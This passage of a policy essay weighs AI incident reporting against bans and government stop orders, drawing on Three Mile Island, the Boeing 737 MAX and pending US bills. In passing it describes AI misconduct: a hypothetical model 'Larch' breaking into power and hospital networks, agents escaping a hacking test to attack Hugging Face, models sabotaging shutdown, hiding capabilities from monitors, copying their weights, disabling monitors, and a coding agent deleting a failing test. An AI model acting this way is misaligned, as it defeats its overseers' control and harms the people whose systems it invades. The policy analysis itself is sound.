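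The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated, and so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that part of the core would have been uncovered, possibly damaging the fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators might make the same mistake again. An engineer at another power company also sent his own analysis of the problem to the manufacturer and the NRC. Nobody told the companies running similar reactors what their operators should do.

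On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and this time the leak lasted more than two hours. The event started almost identically to the one at Davis-Besse, according to an editor's note to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) by Derivan, who had been in charge of the Davis-Besse shift. The operators cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone.

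The regulator had 550 days between the two events, so a faster report would have made little difference. The precursor had occurred, people had detected it, and the authorities knew about it, but the warning was useless because the last of the four steps failed.

The regulator also had something like a risk report. A major federal study in 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large ones the NRC focused on, and could have the same consequences. The commission calculated from the study's figures that the industry should already have expected an accident like Three Mile Island. But the NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed reactor designs.

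An office that receives AI incident reports would need analysts to ask what the engineer asked in his memo. If Larch left a customer's network and stopped only because a connection failed, it would do almost no harm. The analysts should still ask what Larch would have done with a working connection, and whether a more capable model would have found another way through. If the answers were alarming, the office would have to warn other developers and explain what to change.

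The people who receive the reports need expertise too. At Three Mile Island, the people who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person.

### When a ban has the higher expected value

If reporting prevented nearly every catastrophe, a ban would add little safety. If it prevented only 22%, a ban could add a lot. Suppose *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without either policy, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share that reporting would avert and *b* is the share that a ban would avert. A ban has the higher expected value when

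*p* × *L* × (*b* − *r*) > *C*,

where *C* is the extra cost of the ban, including the benefits people would give up.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a ban would avert 60% of catastrophes at an extra cost of $100 billion. The table shows how much more expected loss a ban would prevent than reporting would.

| Probability of catastrophe | Extra loss averted if reporting averts 22% | Extra loss averted if reporting averts 40% |
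|---|---|---|
| 1% | $38 billion | $20 billion |
| 3% | $114 billion | $60 billion |
| 10% | $380 billion | $200 billion |

If reporting averts 22% of catastrophes, a ban is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above about 2.6%. If reporting averts 40%, that threshold rises to 5%. At a probability of 3%, the ban is therefore worth its cost in the first case but not in the second. Improving the official response to reports weakens the case for a ban, even if estimates of AI's danger stay the same.

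The result is just as sensitive to the cost of the ban. If the ban cost people $1 trillion in benefits instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability with the weaker reporting system would rise to about 26%.

Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on its success rate, *b*. If authoritarian states continued the research, as Winter and Bullock expect, *b* might be no higher than *r*, and the ban would not be worth any extra cost, however large the possible loss.

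Those who want a ban think people overestimate *r*, the share of catastrophes that reporting would avert. Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can reliably judge a future model's dangers, and that doubt also applies to officials reading incident reports. If reporting averted only 5% of catastrophes, the break-even probability in the first example would fall to about 1.8%.

Congress could also start with reporting and ban a technology later if the reports became alarming. Unlike an immediate ban, this would let people keep the technology's benefits unless the danger proved real. Winter and Bullock accept that strong regulation could become necessary if serious risks started to appear. But the plan relies on the same four steps as any other use of reports. If legislators needed a year to pass the ban after an alarming report, they might be too late.

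### Irreversible harm and disputed probabilities

The formula works reasonably well for disasters that people can recover from. The president's commission estimated that the Three Mile Island accident would cost between about $1 billion and $1.9 billion if the owners could repair the reactor. Insurers and governments can weigh a cost like that against the benefits of nuclear power, and the industry can retrain its operators afterwards.

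Reporting is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the reports or benefit from the money saved by avoiding a ban. Some scholars therefore treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but reply that the benefits could be just as large, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the loss and the benefit are infinite, comparing them gives no answer.

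An average can also hide how a repeated risk builds up. A 1% chance of extinction each year may look tolerable if AI makes everyone much richer, but humanity's chance of surviving 50 years would be only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. People can't make up for extinction in later years the way an insurer can use premiums from good years to cover a terrible one.

One response is to give extra weight to choices that people can undo. Both policies are partly reversible. Reporting lets a government change its rules as it learns more, and a pause lets people build the technology later if they find a safe way to do it. But companies can't reliably recall a model once its weights have spread, and lifting a pause can't help people who died waiting for a treatment.

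People also disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, and the choice between a ban and reporting can depend on which average of their estimates is used. Suppose half of a group of experts put the probability at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, which is above the 2.6% break-even point and favors a ban. A statistician might instead use the geometric mean to limit the influence of very high estimates. That gives 1%, which favors reporting.

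Incident reports could narrow the disagreement about current models, because officials could count how often agents exceeded their limits and how often monitors caught them. Officials would learn much less about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and so has no incident record, and which might behave quite differently from earlier models.

Winter and Bullock suggest that rough rules of thumb may be the best anyone can do under such uncertainty. They prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might endanger the public until its supporters prove it safe. The historical record is good evidence about technologies in general, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction because it can't include a technology that killed everyone.

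## When should a report lead to a stop?

Governments can also halt a particular model when a report shows that it is too dangerous, while letting companies keep building others. This is a middle course between only collecting reports and banning a class of systems. Aviation regulators do the same when they ground one type of aircraft and let airlines keep flying the rest.

How much safety the power to order a stop adds depends on what evidence officials need, who decides, how long a stop can last and how the developer can challenge it. The power would add little to a reporting law if officials could use it only after a disaster, but if they could use it without having to justify the decision, they could punish companies they disliked.

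### The stop powers on offer

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nobody had been hurt yet. WLRN reports that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

That test is hard to meet while there is still plenty of time to act. Larch took over the replica power network about six weeks before its planned release. Its developer could argue that a blackout isn't imminent while no customer can use the model. After release, the Secretary may have only hours to act.

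Trahan's November outline adds corrective orders, and the SAFE AI Act outline includes an emergency authority. A corrective order normally tells a company to fix a particular problem, so officials might make Larch's developer repair its filter without shutting the model down. Legislators still have to write the statutory text for both outlines and settle what officials must prove, how long an order can last and how a developer can appeal. If the final bills also required officials to show that a catastrophe was imminent, officials would gain little time.

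Bills that require approval before release reverse the default by keeping the model off the market until officials have examined it. The table compares how these powers would apply to Larch. It includes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which is not yet a bill.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Could it stop Larch before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Only if the Secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent |
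| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No: Larch attacked a replica during a structured test |
| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Planned release | National Security Agency | Yes, if the agency finished its review in time |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Planned release | Department of Energy | Yes |
| Amodei's proposal | Unacceptable risk, or too much capability for the safeguards | A qualified agency | Yes, and it could also stop internal use |

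The European Union already has the power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which is a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

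Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill looks backward. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people died or the damage reached $100 million;
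- a model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these categories requires deaths or major damage, so officials could often act before a disaster. But the category of unintended goals is very broad. Officials could apply it to a programming agent that deleted a test its code kept failing. The main safeguard against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

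All four categories exclude conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was structured testing, which the bill does not define. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Congress could resolve this by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

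The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. A company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use might therefore escape the duty for that model. The cost threshold is the same as in California's vetoed SB 1047. But the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could respond to cheaper training without a new law.

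Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could suspend suspicious accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down. The developer would have to preserve the weights and usage data for investigators and warn its customers. Officials would then check that the developer had obeyed and report the reasons for the order to Congress. The Secretary would also have to consider rules that allow milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that relied on Larch could keep using an earlier version while investigators examined the newest one.

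A developer would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no date on which an order would expire.

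Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill, by contrast, lets the developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. An understaffed agency might not read the file in time, which could allow dangerous models to go on sale under that bill and keep harmless ones shut down under Lieu and Moran's. Congress could make a stop expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it and gave written reasons.

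Lieu and Moran's bill does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident occurred. Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually ask whether it was reasonable on the evidence, which gives officials a lot of discretion. Congress could require more proof for longer stops. For example, a well-founded suspicion might justify a one-week stop, while a three-month stop might require officials to show that the danger was more likely real than not.

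A developer that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than shutting down completely. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry the company's managers more than the fine.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

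Amodei wants officials to be able to act well before a danger is imminent. His essay outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that summarizes the plan in detail, the government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release.

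An agency would also set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block any model that passed a threshold without them, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains. Suppose the agency decided that a model able to take over a power network must have weights that are hard to steal and a filter that fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. Larch's developer tested its filter only 300 times, too few to show such a low failure rate. Officials could block Larch without predicting when someone would use it to cause a blackout.

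The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, "perhaps" 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, an agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety research would probably get narrow exceptions. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

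The comparison is good because a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each model had to finish its wait before helping to build the next.

| Waiting period | If each model takes 30 days to build | If each model takes one day to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 365 |
| 14 days | 8 | 24 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
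| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

With a 90-day wait, even an enormous increase in building speed would add only about one generation a year. However, the rule would apply only to "significantly" more capable models. A company could make ten improvements of 5% each, none large enough to trigger a wait, and end up with a model 63% better by the agency's measure. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

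The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, which could become longer. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its ability to detect misuse. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. These steps show that a company can tolerate some delay, but Anthropic can end them at any time.

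### Objections to Amodei's plan

Greg Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. His objection applies to any plan that waits for evidence about a particular model, since a superintelligent system might escape before officials had the evidence. Amodei could answer that his proposed agency could also block training before the model existed, but that would work only if the agency could forecast what the training run would produce.

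Andrew Yoon of CivAI considers the waiting periods too short. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that the plan would let companies get "dangerously close to the line". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day version. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 90 days would add about a year and a half. The agency could extend the wait, which partly answers both critics, but it would have to do so while companies complained about every extra week.

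A long wait could also let foreign competitors catch up. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not wait, two to four waits of 90 days could use up that lead. The loss would be smaller if American companies used the time for other useful work, or if, as Amodei hopes, export controls slowed their Chinese rivals.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In October, Anthropic supported the industry bill, which relied on the imminent-harm test that Amodei now rejects. Congress can adopt a good proposal from a company it distrusts, so it doesn't need to settle whether Amodei is sincere. But it should expect Anthropic to press for weaker wording once there is a bill.

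Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably judge a future model's dangers, and this objection is harder to answer. One reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model nobody can assess stays blocked. Failing to find a problem would then not be a reason to approve a model. But if Westover and Sheffield are right, this rule would block every sufficiently advanced model, and the plan would work much like a ban.

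Others distrust the people who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also fears that large companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Hot Air complains that many outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Congress could reduce both problems by having government staff run the most important tests and by barring evaluators with such ties.

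Lawsuits would provide another check. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. If an official wrongly approved Larch and the developer had been careless, the victims of a blackout could still sue.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The government has already stopped frontier models without any of these bills. In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had published its safety report on the two models on 9 June, and by 17 June Axios was describing the clash in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

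Officials stopped two of the world's most advanced models within days, even though their administration had ruled out mandatory licensing two weeks earlier. This weakens the argument that governments can't act quickly enough. By comparison, a review under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill could take two months. But the case doesn't show that officials would act as quickly on a report about loss of control, especially if the model belonged to a company they liked.

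Export controls are also a poor tool for judging whether a model is safe. They govern which countries and foreign nationals may receive a technology, so they don't address a model that escapes its American developer's control. They can also be too broad, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to cut everyone off. Officials don't have to publish a risk assessment when they impose these controls, so other developers may not learn what they should fix.

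The developer also has fewer ways to object under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. Lieu and Moran's bill, by contrast, would give a developer a deadline for an answer and a named court to go to, and would require the Secretary to explain the order to Congress.

Under the plan Amodei had published earlier that month, officials would have needed outside test results showing unacceptable risks before stopping Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law did not require any test results.

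Better tests won't help if officials have to rush them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios that officials would be under a lot of pressure to act quickly if approvals were tied to a release. She also pointed out that staff could misuse an unreleased model, or it could leak to an adversary. She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. Officials could then learn about Larch before its developer announced a release date and signed up customers.

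### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Stopping too late can be much worse than stopping too early. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted quickly but mildly. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change.

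On 3 December, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, in an analysis that a House committee published a year later. The FAA still did not ground the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis and 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020.

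The FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly for a few more months, and most of the 15 estimated crashes would have come later. If the fleet flew for 45 years, 15 crashes would average one every three years, or roughly a 9% chance of a crash in 97 days. The estimate for that winter would have been lower still, because Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the thousands of aircraft the analysis assumed. With a risk that low, an official could have concluded in good faith that waiting was reasonable.

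But the estimate assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the system, as instructed, but they could not raise the nose by hand and apparently turned the power back on. The FAA had treated new instructions as a safeguard without good evidence that they would work in a real emergency.

Officials could make the same mistake with Larch. After Larch attacked a hospital, its developer might update the filter and predict only a small chance of another attack before the next version was ready. If that prediction depended on the filter working, officials would need to test the filter before relying on it. They could restrict Larch's access to outside networks in the meantime.

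### Automatic triggers or official judgment

A law could, for example, automatically suspend any model for 14 days after it enters an outside organization's systems without permission. Officials would not have to overrule a powerful company or take the blame for a costly stop, and developers would know the consequence in advance. A similar rule in aviation, grounding any new type of aircraft after a fatal crash linked to its design, could have prevented the Ethiopian crash.

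A rule that automatically stops a model after a reported incident can't account for the circumstances. A model that opened one harmless file by mistake would be stopped for as long as one that took over a hospital's network. If millions of people used the first model, stopping it might do far more harm than the incident.

Suppose companies have 100 serious incidents in a year. Ten involve models that would each go on to cause a $1 billion disaster, and the other 90 models would do no further harm. An automatic rule stops nine of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones. Officials using their own judgment stop five dangerous models and five harmless ones. Every needless stop costs $50 million.

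| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Needless stops | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, companies report everything | 1 | 40 | $3 billion |
| Official judgment, companies report everything | 5 | 5 | $5.25 billion |
| Automatic, companies hide 40% of incidents | 4.6 | 24 | $5.8 billion |

If every company reports honestly, the automatic rule costs less here than relying on officials' judgment, unless each disaster costs less than about $440 million. The rule loses this advantage if companies hide 40% of incidents for fear of an automatic stop. Relying on officials' judgment can also discourage reporting, but companies may be more willing to report a minor incident if they expect officials to treat it as minor.

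A shorter stop for developers that report their own incidents would encourage reporting. Suppose a developer that reports an incident must stop for seven days, while one that hides it must stop for 60 days if anyone finds out. Hiding leads to a longer expected stop when the chance of discovery is above about 12% (7 ÷ 60). Below that, the developer would still gain by staying silent, so the shorter stop works only alongside whistleblowers and audits.

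Congress could combine the two approaches by making a brief, limited restriction automatic and leaving anything longer to officials. The automatic restriction should depend on facts that are hard to dispute, such as a model entering another organization's network, copying its own weights outside the developer's systems or disabling a monitor. If Larch did any of these, it might lose internet access for seven days but keep answering customers' questions. Officials would examine the logs during that week, then lift the restriction, order a repair or suspend the model. To keep Larch restricted after that, they would have to give reasons that a court could review.
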